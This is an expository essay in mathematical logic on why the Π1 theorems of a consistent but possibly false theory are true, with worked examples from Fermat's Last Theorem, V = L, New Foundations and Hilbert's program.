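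Gödel described ω-consistency as much weaker than soundness, and Salehi examines how much weaker it is. Every ω-consistent theory is Π3-sound. Suppose a theory T proves a false Π3 sentence "for every x, for some y, for every z, δ(x, y, z)". Then for some number k, T proves the false sentence "for some y, for every z, δ(k, y, z)". For each number n, some z makes δ(k, n, z) false, and T proves this because it is a true Σ1 sentence. So T proves that a suitable y exists but refutes every candidate 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes it ω-inconsistent.

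The guarantee does not extend to Σ3 sentences, since Georg Kreisel showed in 1955 that an ω-consistent theory can prove a false one. One example is PA plus the axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent", which resembles A but with ω-consistency in place of consistency. Salehi proves that this theory is ω-consistent, although its extra axiom is a false Σ3 sentence.

In the other direction, Σₙ-soundness does not imply ω-consistency, however large n is. For each n, some true Πₙ₊₁ sentence "for every x, σ(x)" does not follow from PA and the true Πₙ sentences. Adding its negation to PA, along with σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on, gives a theory T. T is ω-inconsistent because it proves each of these instances and also proves that σ(x) fails for some x. But the true Πₙ sentences imply each instance, so T is consistent with all the true Πₙ sentences and is therefore Σₙ-sound.

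So ω-consistency is stronger than Σ2-soundness, but it neither implies nor follows from Σ3-soundness. *Gödel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) reports that n-consistency, which restricts ω-consistency to simpler formulas, is equivalent to Σₙ-soundness when n is 0, 1 or 2, but not when n is 3 or more. Craig Smoryński called ω-consistency "pointless", and Salehi agrees that logicians could do without it. The soundness levels are more useful for deciding which theorems to believe. For each form of theorem, the following table lists a belief about T that guarantees the theorem's truth, assuming that T extends Q.

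| Form of theorem | Belief about T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | T is consistent | This program halts within a trillion steps |
| Π1 | T is consistent | Goldbach's conjecture |
| Σ1 | T is Σ1-sound | This program halts |
| Π2 | T is Σ1-sound | There are infinitely many twin primes |
| Σ2 | T is Σ2-sound | There are only finitely many twin primes |
| Π3 | T is Σ2-sound | For every k ≥ 1, only finitely many pairs of perfect powers differ by k |
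| Any arithmetical sentence | T is sound | Induction for a formula of any complexity |

A particular theorem may need less trust than its row suggests. For example, someone who has run the program and seen it halt doesn't need to trust a theory's proof that it halts.

### Statements that a proof exists

For any sentence φ, □T φ is a Σ1 sentence, even if φ is Π1. A consistent theory T may therefore prove that φ has a proof in T when φ has none.

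This happens in A. Its extra axiom is □PA ⊥, and A proves that every proof in PA is also a proof in A. So A proves □A ⊥. Since everything follows from a contradiction, A also proves □A φ for every sentence φ, including 0 = 1. Yet if PA is consistent, A does not prove 0 = 1.

Suppose Anna's colleague gives her a derivation in A of "A proves Goldbach's conjecture" instead of a derivation of the conjecture itself. She learns nothing about even numbers from it, because A also proves "A refutes Goldbach's conjecture". If she believed that A was Σ1-sound, she could infer that A proves the conjecture without seeing the proof. But she knows that A is not Σ1-sound, so she needs the actual proof.

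Statements of unprovability are safer. "T does not prove φ" is Π1, so if a consistent extension of Q proves this sentence, the sentence is true.

The same example shows that a consistent theory can have a false Gödel sentence. A Gödel sentence of T is a sentence γ for which T proves "γ if and only if T does not prove γ". The sentence 0 = 1 is a Gödel sentence of A, because A refutes both 0 = 1 and "A does not prove 0 = 1", and so proves that the two are equivalent. This contradicts an old argument, made by many authors, that the Gödel sentences of any consistent theory with enough arithmetic are true because they are equivalent to their own unprovability and are in fact unprovable. Assadi and Salehi show that for extensions T of PA, all Π1 Gödel sentences of T are true if and only if T + Con(T) is consistent.

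### Adding a true sentence to a consistent theory

Mathematicians often use an established result as a starting point for further proofs. Adding a result to a theory that is merely consistent can make the theory inconsistent, even if the result is a true Π1 sentence. For example, Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence if PA is consistent. Adding it to A gives a theory with both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) as axioms, which proves everything, including the false claim about 5,777.

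Adding a theory's own Π1 theorems as axioms is harmless, because the theory already proves them. Adding true Σ1 sentences is also harmless, because any extension of Q proves them. The danger comes from adding true Π1 sentences learned elsewhere.

A theory stays consistent no matter which true Π1 sentences we add to it if and only if it is Σ1-sound. This is the n = 1 case of the result about Σₙ-soundness above. *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017) defines 1-consistency as staying consistent under all such additions. Believing that a theory is consistent is therefore not enough for anyone who wants to keep adding verified Π1 results to it.

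Salehi proves a similar result for ω-consistency. Adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory leaves it ω-consistent, but adding a true Π3 sentence may not. For example, "PA is ω-consistent" is a true Π3 sentence, but it contradicts the ω-consistent theory formed by adding "PA is ω-inconsistent" to PA.

### True conclusions from false lemmas

A Π1 theorem can be true even if a lemma in its proof is false. Suppose the colleague first proves in PA that Goldbach's conjecture holds if PA is inconsistent. He then uses the extra axiom of A to conclude that PA is inconsistent, and so that the conjecture holds. The conclusion is true if A is consistent, but the lemma "PA is inconsistent" is false. Someone who used this lemma elsewhere could conclude that the search program halts.

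Anna can sort the lines of the proof by their form. Each line that is a Π1 sentence is a theorem of A, so she may keep it. She may also keep any line he derived without the extra axiom, if she believes PA is sound. She can use a Σ1 lemma if the proof gives a particular number that verifies it, since she can check that number. The other lines helped reach the conclusion, but the consistency of A gives her no reason to believe them.

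In this case, the colleague didn't need the false axiom, because if A proves a Π1 sentence π, PA proves it too. Since A proves π, PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then π", and so also "if π is false, PA is consistent". We can carry out the rest of the argument in PA. If π is false, then ¬π is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and therefore proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can formalise, PA is then inconsistent. But if PA is inconsistent, π is true, which contradicts the assumption that π is false. So PA proves π.

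Depending on the axiom, a consistent theory with a false axiom can prove Π1 sentences that PA does not. For example, PA with the added axioms Con(PA) and "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent" proves Con(PA). If PA is sound, the second added axiom is false, but the theory is still consistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

### Pooling Π1 theorems

It is safe to collect Π1 theorems from several consistent theories, although it is risky to add one to another theory. Let B be PA + Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is sound. A and B contradict each other, so a theory with the axioms of both would prove every sentence. But if A and B are consistent and both extend Q, all their Π1 theorems are true, so those theorems cannot contradict one another.

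If Anna believes PA is sound, she may add a Π1 result from A and another from B to it. The resulting theory is sound, so she can accept whatever it proves, including Σ1 sentences. She should not add the result from B to A, because it might be Con(PA), which would make A inconsistent if A proves ¬Con(PA).

It also follows that if one consistent extension of Q proves a Π1 sentence and another refutes it, the sentence is true and the theory that refutes it has proved a false Σ1 sentence. For example, B proves Con(PA) and A refutes it, so PA is consistent if B is.

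Σ1 theorems cannot be pooled like this. Consider a program that searches the proofs of PA for a proof that the program itself does not output 0, or a proof that it does not output 1. If it first finds a proof that it does not output 0, it outputs 0 and halts. If it first finds a proof that it does not output 1, it outputs 1 and halts. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.

If PA is consistent, the program never finds such a proof. Suppose it found a proof that it does not output 0. It would then output 0, and PA would prove that it does, since this is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA would be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to 1. So PA does not refute "the program outputs 0" or "the program outputs 1", and adding either sentence to PA gives a consistent theory. Each of these theories proves that the program halts, but it never does.

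Pooling also works at higher levels. If two theories are Σ1-sound, all the Π2 theorems of both are true, even if the theories contradict each other about more complex sentences. At any level, each theory in the pool has to meet the condition by itself. A single inconsistent theory would add every false Π1 sentence to the pool.

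## Certifying a claim with a theory one does not believe

Anna accepted Goldbach's conjecture by reasoning in PA, which she believes, about a proof in A, which she used only as a source of proofs. We call the theory a reasoner believes her base theory, B, and the theory whose proofs she merely uses T. She may think some axioms of T are false. In a more realistic example from Smith, someone deduces Goldbach's conjecture from the usual axioms of set theory plus the negation of the axiom of choice. Few people think this is the right theory of sets, but almost everyone accepts that it is consistent, so the deduction would establish the conjecture.

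B should be sound, and it should include EA so that it can prove general facts about proofs. PA includes EA directly, and ZFC includes it through a translation.

### The procedure

To certify a claim with T, the reasoner does the following:

1. She writes the claim as a Π1 sentence φ.
2. She checks an actual proof of φ in T.
3. She checks that T contains or interprets Q, and that the sentence T proves is a correct translation of φ.
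4. She states Con(T) as an assumption.
5. She asserts φ, and none of the lemmas in the proof.

Writing the claim in Π1 form can require a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but mathematicians have proved that it is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. The reasoner needs a proof in B that the Π1 sentence implies the original claim. A proof in T is not enough, because T's consistency does not guarantee that the implication is true.

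Mathematicians can leave the checking of long proofs to a proof assistant, a program that verifies every inference in a proof written in a formal language, but they then rely on the program as well as the theory. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let the proof assistant Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. One precaution is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof. According to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), several such checkers accepted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while some further checks were still running. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library separately confirmed that the formal statement matched the usual definition of the hypothesis.

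The statement needs a separate check because a proof checker cannot detect when a correct proof proves the wrong sentence. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A formal version that left out the word "positive" would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A version that mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2 would be trivially true, and the checker would accept a very short proof of it.

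The reasoner must also use the same translation for φ as for the axioms of Q. If we translate "number" as "member of the set {0, 1}", ZFC proves that every number is 0 or 1. This proof is correct but establishes nothing about the natural numbers, because the axioms of Q fail under this translation.

### Deriving the claim from Con(T)

Let φ be "for every x, δ(x)", with δ bounded, and suppose that the reasoner has checked a proof of φ in T. EA proves that Con(T) implies Π1 reflection for T, so B, which includes EA, proves

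Con(T) → (□T φ → φ).

B also proves □T φ, a true Σ1 sentence witnessed by the code of the checked proof. If T contains Q only through a translation, B must prove that T proves the translated axioms of Q, which it can do from seven proofs in T, one for each axiom.

B therefore proves the conditional Con(T) → φ, and B + Con(T) proves φ. A reasoner unwilling to assume that T is consistent can still assert the conditional. The axioms of T occur in this argument only as strings of symbols in proofs, so the argument holds even if B refutes some of them.

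The procedure can establish claims that B does not prove by itself. For example, if B is PA and T is ZFC, it can establish Con(PA), which ZFC proves.

### When B proves only that a proof exists

The argument uses the checked proof only to establish □T φ. If B proves □T φ in some other way, the rest of the argument is unchanged, so B + Con(T) still proves φ.

For example, logicians often show that one theory is a conservative extension of another, meaning that it proves no new sentences in the language of the smaller theory. PA can prove that the set theory NGB, which adds classes to the sets of ZFC, is a conservative extension of ZFC. If someone gives Anna a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in NGB, she can conclude that ZFC also proves the conjecture, even if no one has written down a ZFC proof. She then needs only Con(ZFC) to accept the conjecture.

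Here she relies on B for a Σ1 sentence, so it matters that she trusts B. A Σ1-sound base theory proves □T φ only if T proves φ, whereas A proves □A φ for every φ.

If we need only the truth of φ, it is enough that B + Con(T) is consistent, because φ is a Π1 theorem of that theory. The example of A does not meet even this condition, because A + Con(A) is inconsistent.

### How the reasoner looks from outside

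Suppose an observer sees only the reasoner's assertions, which are theorems of B and Π1 sentences that she has certified with T. If B is sound and T is consistent, these assertions and all their consequences are true. The observer will therefore never find a false assertion, even if T is a theory like A.

The observer therefore cannot tell from Anna's assertions what she thinks of T. Someone who believed every axiom of T but reported only its Π1 theorems would add the same sentences to those of B. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to ask about sentences of other forms. If asked whether the search for a contradiction in PA halts, a believer in A would say that it does, and Anna would say that it does not.

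The observer would also never see two such reasoners disagree about a Π1 sentence, even if their theories contradict each other. This is a theorem about Π1 sentences, but the set theories that mathematicians study agree about much more. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, notes that many natural extensions of ZFC contradict each other and yet do not diverge on any arithmetical statement. This wider agreement has been observed in known examples but not proved, since no one has a precise definition of "natural" to use in a proof.

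### How confident to be

A reasoner may be unsure whether T is consistent. Her credence in a sentence is her degree of belief in it, measured from 0 to 1 and written P. Once she has checked the proof, she knows that Con(T) implies φ, so if her credences obey the laws of probability,

P(φ) ≥ P(Con(T)).

This does not depend on her credence in the axioms of T. She can be certain that one of them is false and still have a credence of 0.99 in φ.

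The bound is only a minimum, because φ may be true even if T is inconsistent. Suppose her credence in Con(T) is 0.95, and she thinks φ has a 60 percent chance of being true if T is inconsistent. Her credence in φ should then be 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98.

If she is also unsure about the checking, let C be the claim that the proof is correct, that T interprets Q and that the translation is right. Then φ follows from C and Con(T) together, and

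P(φ) ≥ P(C) + P(Con(T)) − 1.

If her credence is 0.98 in C and 0.99 in Con(T), her credence in φ should be at least 0.97. When the proof is hundreds of pages long, C may be more doubtful than Con(T).

The inequality also limits how confident she can be that T is consistent. Suppose that before seeing the proof, she had a credence of 0.9 in Con(T) and 0.3 in φ. After checking it, she has to become more confident in φ, less confident in Con(T), or both, and the laws of probability alone do not determine which.

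### What a counterexample would produce

Anyone who found a number n for which δ(n) is false could combine the calculation that refutes δ(n) with the checked proof of φ to derive an explicit contradiction in T. If T only interprets Q, they would first have to replace each axiom of Q used in the calculation with a proof in T of its translation.

If T turned out to be inconsistent, the reasoner would lose her grounds for every claim she had certified with T, including the true ones. She could still believe B, unless B proves Con(T), which would then be a false theorem of B. The contradiction might not show which axiom of T to give up. A contradiction in T would not by itself provide a counterexample to φ, because it might have nothing to do with φ.

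### Fermat's Last Theorem

The language of arithmetic has no symbol for powers, but a single number can code the list x, x², …, xⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem then becomes a Π1 sentence about all positive x, y and z, all n greater than 2, and all codes of such lists for x, y and z. It states that the last entries of the x and y lists never add up to the last entry of the z list.

Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. To apply the procedure to this proof, we need to know which theory it belongs to. McLarty (2010), in *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem?*, distinguishes the assumptions that the published proof in fact uses, through the works it cites, from those it needs in principle.

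Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses universes, which Alexander Grothendieck introduced to organise algebraic geometry. A universe is an uncountable set that contains the members and the power set (the set of all subsets) of each of its members, and the range of every function from one of its members into the universe. McLarty traces the use of universes through the citations. At a crucial step, Wiles cites Barry Mazur, who cites a volume by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné whose general theorems place small arithmetical structures inside very large ones. Every universe is a model of ZFC, so the existence of a universe implies Con(ZFC), and ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that one exists. Let ZFC + U be ZFC with the axiom that there is a universe. Someone who thinks that there are no universes can still accept Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of a proof in ZFC + U, if she believes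 that ZFC + U is consistent.

She may be able to assume less. McLarty reports that known methods can replace universes with ZFC in such proofs, although no one publishes the proofs in that form or has stated a precise general theorem that this can be done. Here people have good grounds to believe that a proof in T exists but have not written it out. He adds that no one who has looked at Wiles's proof doubts that it could be carried out using sets only 7 or 8 levels above the natural numbers, though it would be less well organised.

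*The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* (McLarty, 2011) shows how to develop Grothendieck's tools in a much weaker setting than ZFC. Finite order arithmetic deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on up to any fixed finite level. An equivalent set theory proves for each particular n, such as 12, that you can take the power set of the natural numbers n times, but it doesn't prove that you can do so for every n. McLarty handles the large structures by adding classes and collections to this set theory in a conservative extension.

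| Theory | Position of Fermat's Last Theorem | Assumption for someone who believes PA |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC + U | The published proof cites works that use universes | ZFC + U is consistent |
| ZFC | Known devices eliminate the universes | ZFC is consistent |
| Finite order arithmetic | The theory supports Grothendieck's general tools | Finite order arithmetic is consistent |
| PA | Angus Macintyre has outlined a programme for a proof | None |
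| EFA, essentially EA under another name | Harvey Friedman conjectures that there is a proof | None |

Con(ZFC + U) implies Con(ZFC), which implies that finite order arithmetic is consistent. A reasoner's credence in the consistency of either weaker theory should therefore be at least as high as her credence in Con(ZFC + U). Proving the theorem in one of the weaker theories instead can raise, but not lower, the minimum credence she should have in it.

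A proof in PA would remove the need for the assumption, at least for someone who believes PA. Macintyre plans to replace the real numbers and similar systems in Wiles's argument with finite approximations. McLarty describes this as a huge amount of work that depends on numerical bounds unknown when he wrote.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof that its AI model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard commented that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. For the procedure, these are the axioms of Lean's type theory, which is itself strong. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that this theory is consistent if ZFC plus n universes is consistent for every finite n. Anthropic states in a document released with the proof that humans wrote no Lean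 except the one-line statement of the theorem, so that line and the definitions it uses are the place to start checking the translation. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* classes the result as verification, not new mathematics. The result gives a reasoner more confidence in C, the claim that the proof is correct, but no new reason to believe Con(T).

A counterexample to the theorem would show that all these theories that prove it are inconsistent. The numbers 3,987¹² + 4,365¹² and 4,472¹² agree in their first ten digits, so a pocket calculator may show them as equal. If they were equal, the calculation would lead to a contradiction in each of these theories. They are not equal, because 3 divides both 3,987 and 4,365, and therefore the sum, but does not divide 4,472¹².

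### A proof from V = L

Kurt Gödel's axiom V = L states that every set is constructible. The constructible sets, which make up L, appear in stages that continue through the infinite ordinals. Each stage adds only the collections of earlier sets that a formula can define. Many set theorists think the axiom is false because it leaves out too many sets. For example, it implies that there are no measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number.

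Suppose a set theorist believes ZFC and believes that a measurable cardinal exists. Her colleague proves a Π1 sentence φ in ZFC + V = L. His proof uses as lemmas the nonexistence of measurable cardinals, which she rejects, and the continuum hypothesis, about which she has no opinion. She checks the proof and the translation, then asserts φ but neither lemma.

Her base theory already proves Con(T), so she doesn't need to assume it. The existence of a measurable cardinal implies Con(ZFC), and Gödel proved that if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + V = L. Since her base theory proves Con(T), it also proves φ, even though it refutes one of T's axioms.

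For this particular axiom, she could also have used a more direct argument. ZFC proves that each of its own axioms holds among the constructible sets, and so does V = L. So if ZFC + V = L proves φ, ZFC proves that φ holds among the constructible sets. The sets that stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on are all constructible, and addition and multiplication give the same results there as among all sets. So φ means the same thing in both cases, and ZFC proves φ itself.

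This argument works for every arithmetical sentence. If her colleague had proved the twin prime conjecture from V = L, she could have accepted that too. The consistency of T would not have been enough, because the conjecture is Π2. McLarty similarly notes that adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC yields no new arithmetical theorems, while adding the existence of a universe does.

The direct argument depends on special facts about constructible sets, and some consistent extensions of ZFC have no similar argument. One of these is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), the counterpart of A in set theory. A reasoner who uses this theory can still certify its Π1 theorems by the general procedure.

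## Reasons to think a theory consistent without thinking it true

The certification procedure assumes Con(T), so a claim that Anna certifies is only as secure as her reasons for thinking that T is consistent. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove assumptions of this kind. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl had argued that mathematicians were not entitled to reason about infinite collections as if they were complete. Hilbert wanted to keep that reasoning and planned to defend it with an elementary proof that it never leads to a contradiction.

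### Real and ideal statements

Hilbert began with a part of arithmetic that he thought all scientific reasoning presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains that the objects of this arithmetic are numerals written as rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that 11 followed by 111 gives the same row as 111 followed by 11. Hilbert also allowed bounded quantifiers, since they only abbreviate finite lists of cases. He called this kind of reasoning finitary.

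General statements, such as "1 + n = n + 1 for every n", were harder for him to place. He accepted them as claims that assert something once someone supplies a numeral for n. But he thought their negations had no finitary meaning, because nobody can try every number. These general statements correspond roughly to Π1 sentences, which include the statement that a theory is consistent.

In 1926 Hilbert introduced a distinction between real and ideal formulas. By 1928 he counted as real only formulas without variables, which a calculation can check directly. Ideal formulas resemble imaginary numbers, which can appear partway through a calculation whose result is about ordinary numbers. Weyl asked why the consistency of a game with formulas should give anyone a reason to believe its results. Hilbert answered that a consistent ideal theory that includes the finitary calculations cannot prove a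 false real formula, which is essentially the argument for the main result about Π1 theorems. He added that a finitary consistency proof would turn any ideal proof of a general finitary statement into a finitary one.

*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) describes the method Hilbert had in mind. His full system contains, for each formula A(x), a term εx A(x), which stands for some x that satisfies A if there is one. "For some x, A(x)" can then be written without a quantifier, as A(εx A(x)). The finitary part has no ε-terms. To remove them from a derivation, one gives each the value 0 and checks the axioms the derivation uses. If an axiom comes out false, one changes a value to repair it and checks again. If the process always stops, it turns every derivation of a real formula into a finitary one. Since no finitary derivation ends in 0 = 1, the full system would then be consistent.

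The hard part was proving that the process always stops. Wilhelm Ackermann published a proof for a system of analysis in 1924, but it contained a mistake. John von Neumann gave a correct proof for a system without induction. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved number theory consistent. Von Neumann later found a counterexample to Ackermann's revised procedure.

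### What Gödel's second theorem left of the plan

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). A finitary proof of Con(PA) would therefore have to use some step that PA cannot formalise. Gödel and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, at first thought such a proof might exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that PA can formalise all the methods Hilbert's school treated as finitary.

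Philosophers still disagree about which methods are finitary. William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory with functions defined by simple recursions and with induction for formulas without quantifiers. Charles Parsons allows less, excluding even exponentiation. Georg Kreisel allows as much as PA proves. None of these versions can prove Con(PA), so none of them rescues Hilbert's plan.

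Gödel's theorem means that a proof of Con(T) has to use some principle that T does not prove, so the proof can only persuade someone who accepts that principle. The theorem does not rule out consistency proofs in general, and it does not affect EA's proof that if T is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true.

### Gentzen's proof for PA

Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) in 1936 using such a principle, which states that no sequence of certain expressions can keep getting smaller forever. The expressions are built from 0 by addition and by raising a symbol ω to a power, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω² + 3. One compares two of them by looking at their largest powers first, much as one compares two numbers by their leading digits. They represent the ordinals below the infinite ordinal ε₀.

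Gentzen assigned an expression to each derivation in PA and gave a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller expression. Repeating the procedure would make the expressions decrease forever, which is impossible, so PA has no derivation of a contradiction.

Gentzen's consistency proof for PA is finitary except for the claim that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends. PA proves the corresponding claim for each ordinal smaller than ε₀, but not for ε₀. Gentzen called the claim "indisputable", and the ordinal notations are finite strings of symbols that a very weak theory can handle. But the proof's conclusion is only as credible as this claim, and someone who doubts Con(PA) may doubt the claim too.

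We can carry out Gentzen's proof in PRA plus the descent principle for formulas without quantifiers. This theory proves Con(PA) but not all of PA's induction axioms. Someone suspicious of induction for formulas with many quantifiers can therefore accept the proof, and with it the Π1 theorems of PA, without believing all of PA's axioms.

### Relative consistency

A relative consistency proof shows that one theory is consistent if another is. Hilbert used one in his work on geometry. He interpreted the axioms in the plane of pairs of real numbers, so any contradiction in the geometry would produce a contradiction in the theory of the real numbers.

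Heck's *Consistency and the Theory of Truth* explains why a theory is consistent if a consistent theory interprets it. Suppose a theory B interprets a theory T, so that B proves the translation of each axiom of T. A derivation of a contradiction in T uses only finitely many axioms. If we translate the derivation and put B's proofs of the translated axioms in front of it, we get a derivation of a contradiction in B. Fairly weak theories of arithmetic can prove that this transformation works, so they prove "if B is consistent, then T is consistent".

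Gödel's consistency proof for V = L is of this kind. He reads "every set" as "every constructible set", as in the direct argument about V = L above, but he needs only ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), where that argument started from ZFC. A contradiction in ZF + V = L would therefore yield one in ZF.

V = L implies the axiom of choice, since the stages at which constructible sets appear can be used to well-order them. So a mathematician who thinks the axiom of choice is false can still conclude that ZFC is consistent if ZF is. The proof assumes nothing about whether all sets are constructible. It doesn't help someone who doubts Con(ZF), because any inconsistency in ZF would also be an inconsistency in ZF + V = L.

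### A machine-checked proof for New Foundations

For most of its history, the set theory New Foundations, or NF, had no such proof. W. V. Quine proposed it in 1937 as a simplification of a theory of types. In that theory, individuals have type 0, sets of individuals have type 1, sets of those sets have type 2, and so on. The formula "x is a member of y" is grammatical only when y is one type above x. Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves therefore cannot be defined, because "x is a member of x" is not grammatical.

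Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency*, explains how Quine got from the theory of types to NF. Every theorem of the theory of types remains a theorem if we raise all its types by one, so the types look like copies of each other. Quine proposed to treat them as the same. NF has no types, but a formula defines a set only if one could assign its variables types that make it grammatical in the theory of types. One such formula is "x = x", so NF has a set of all sets.

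Someone who believes ZFC will think NF is false as a description of sets. ZFC proves that there is no set of all sets, and Ernst Specker proved in 1953 that NF refutes the axiom of choice. Specker's result made people worry that NF was inconsistent. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved that a variant called NFU is consistent. NFU weakens one axiom of NF to allow many different objects that have no members. Jensen's proof didn't carry over to NF.

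In 1995 Holmes proved that NF is consistent if and only if a theory called tangled type theory is. In that theory each type behaves like a collection of all definable sets of objects from *every* lower type, not just from the one immediately below. Holmes recalls that the theory seemed so strange that he gave up any belief that NF was consistent, though he didn't come to believe it was inconsistent.

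Randall Holmes claimed from 2010 to have a proof that NF is consistent, but others found it very hard to check. He reports in *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page* that one version contained a serious gap, which he repaired in November 2023. Sky Wilshaw then completed a formal verification in Lean. In the 2024 version of *New Foundations is consistent*, Holmes and Wilshaw (2015) describe even the formalised proof as "insanely involved".

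Lean Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent* reports that Lean verified the existence of a model of tangled type theory. The step from there to Con(NF) is proved on paper. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its English version, so Holmes checked the conclusion by hand and found it correctly stated.

The verification removes most of the doubt about the steps of the proof, but it still depends on Lean's underlying theory. The construction needs much less than that theory provides. Before the verification, Chow (2022) wrote in *The consistency of NF in Lean?* that the model could be built in ZF and probably in something weaker. Holmes and Wilshaw expect that NF is no stronger than Mac Lane set theory, a small fragment of ZFC, but they have not worked out a proof.

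NF also proves that there are infinitely many objects, and its natural numbers satisfy the axioms of Q. A set theorist who accepts the consistency proof can therefore trust NF's proofs of Π1 sentences. If someone derived Goldbach's conjecture in NF using the existence of a universal set and the failure of choice, she could accept the conjecture while rejecting both lemmas.

### A long record without contradiction

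Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century, and nobody has found a contradiction in it. This is evidence for Con(ZFC), whether or not the axioms are true, provided that someone would probably have found a contradiction by now if there were one.

Failure to find a contradiction is stronger evidence of consistency if people have looked hard, and weaker if the shortest contradiction might be long. Bertrand Russell found a short one in Gottlob Frege's system in 1902, nine years after Frege published the first volume describing it. Holmes and Wilshaw mention a similar case, in which the first edition of Quine's *Mathematical Logic* added further classes to NF and the resulting system was inconsistent. Quine corrected it in the second edition of 1951.

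Longer contradictions might go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose we add to Q the false claim that every odd number above 1 is a prime plus twice a square. Someone checking odd numbers in order would find no contradiction until 5,777. Another theory could have a contradiction too long for anyone to write down. Its Π1 theorems could still be false, because the proof of the main result applies only to theories with no contradiction of any length.

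The lack of a known contradiction is better evidence of consistency for ZFC than for a new theory that few people have studied. It is also stronger evidence when a theory has links to other parts of mathematics, since a contradiction could then turn up in many places. But this evidence would be hard to quantify, and it is less direct than a consistency proof from principles one already believes.

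### The objection that consistency depends on truth

Heck sets out the most familiar argument that PA is consistent as follows. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not a theorem, and so PA is consistent. If this is the best reason for believing that a theory is consistent, someone who thinks the theory is false cannot use it.

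The argument relies on reasoning about truth, and Franks (2005), in *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, points out that the soundness of such reasoning is a stronger claim than the consistency it is supposed to establish. This is why Gentzen wanted constructive proofs that transform one derivation into another. Heck shows that if T has finitely many axioms, adding a theory of truth for T to a theory of syntax gives a theory of the same logical strength as adding Con(T). A person who doubts Con(T) therefore has little reason to grant the argument's premises.

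Relative consistency proofs can also give good support for a theory's consistency when we can't argue from its truth. For example, Gödel's proof gives a set theorist who rejects V = L a reason to think that ZF + V = L is consistent. Jensen's work on NFU is an even clearer case. As Holmes reports, Jensen proved that NFU is consistent with the axiom that there are infinitely many objects, in the technical sense NFU gives to "infinite", and also with the negation of that axiom. Both resulting theories are consistent, but they contradict each other, so at most one is true.

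In each case the axioms hold of something, even if they don't hold of what they were meant to describe. For example, V = L holds of the constructible sets. Consistency requires only that the axioms hold under some interpretation, so one can believe a theory consistent while denying that its axioms hold under the intended interpretation.

The objection still has some force against the theory whose consistency a relative proof assumes. The set theorist probably believes Con(ZF) because she believes ZF. But then she relies on the truth of ZF, not of V = L. So the objection shows that she has to believe some theory, but not that she has to believe T.

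### Detlefsen's defence of Hilbert

Many philosophers have read Hilbert as an instrumentalist, who takes no view on whether ideal mathematics is true and treats it as a tool for obtaining real statements. Michael Hallett instead reads him as holding that ideal elements, once mathematicians have accepted them, exist in the same sense as the theoretical entities of physics. Instrumentalism is closer to what Anna does with A, and Michael Detlefsen has defended it against Gödel's theorems.

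Gödel showed that T does not prove the sentence Con(T). One of Detlefsen's arguments is that other sentences may express the consistency of T equally well, and that T proves some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these sentences depend on unusual notions of proof that Hilbert would probably have rejected, and cites related criticism by Michael Resnik, David Auerbach and Mark Steiner.

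*Proving Unprovability* (Whittle 2017) gives an example in which an ordinary proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation is as short or shorter. A sentence and its negation can't then both have proofs that count, and PA can prove this about its own proofs. But the same would be true of Frege's inconsistent system, so consistency in this sense doesn't protect someone who wants to rely on ordinary proofs.

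Detlefsen also argued that finitary mathematics might include a version of the ω-rule, which lets one conclude "for every x, φ(x)" from a demonstration that each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable. He held that this rule is finitary even though a formal system cannot capture it. Aleksandar Ignjatović criticised the proposal.

Craig Smoryński thinks Gödel's first theorem is already enough to defeat Hilbert's program. Let S be a theory of real mathematics and T a theory of ideal mathematics that includes it. The first theorem gives a true Π1 sentence G that S does not prove. T proves G, because it contains all the mathematics needed to show that G is true. If general statements such as G count as real, then ideal mathematics proves a real statement that real mathematics cannot, contrary to Hilbert's aim.

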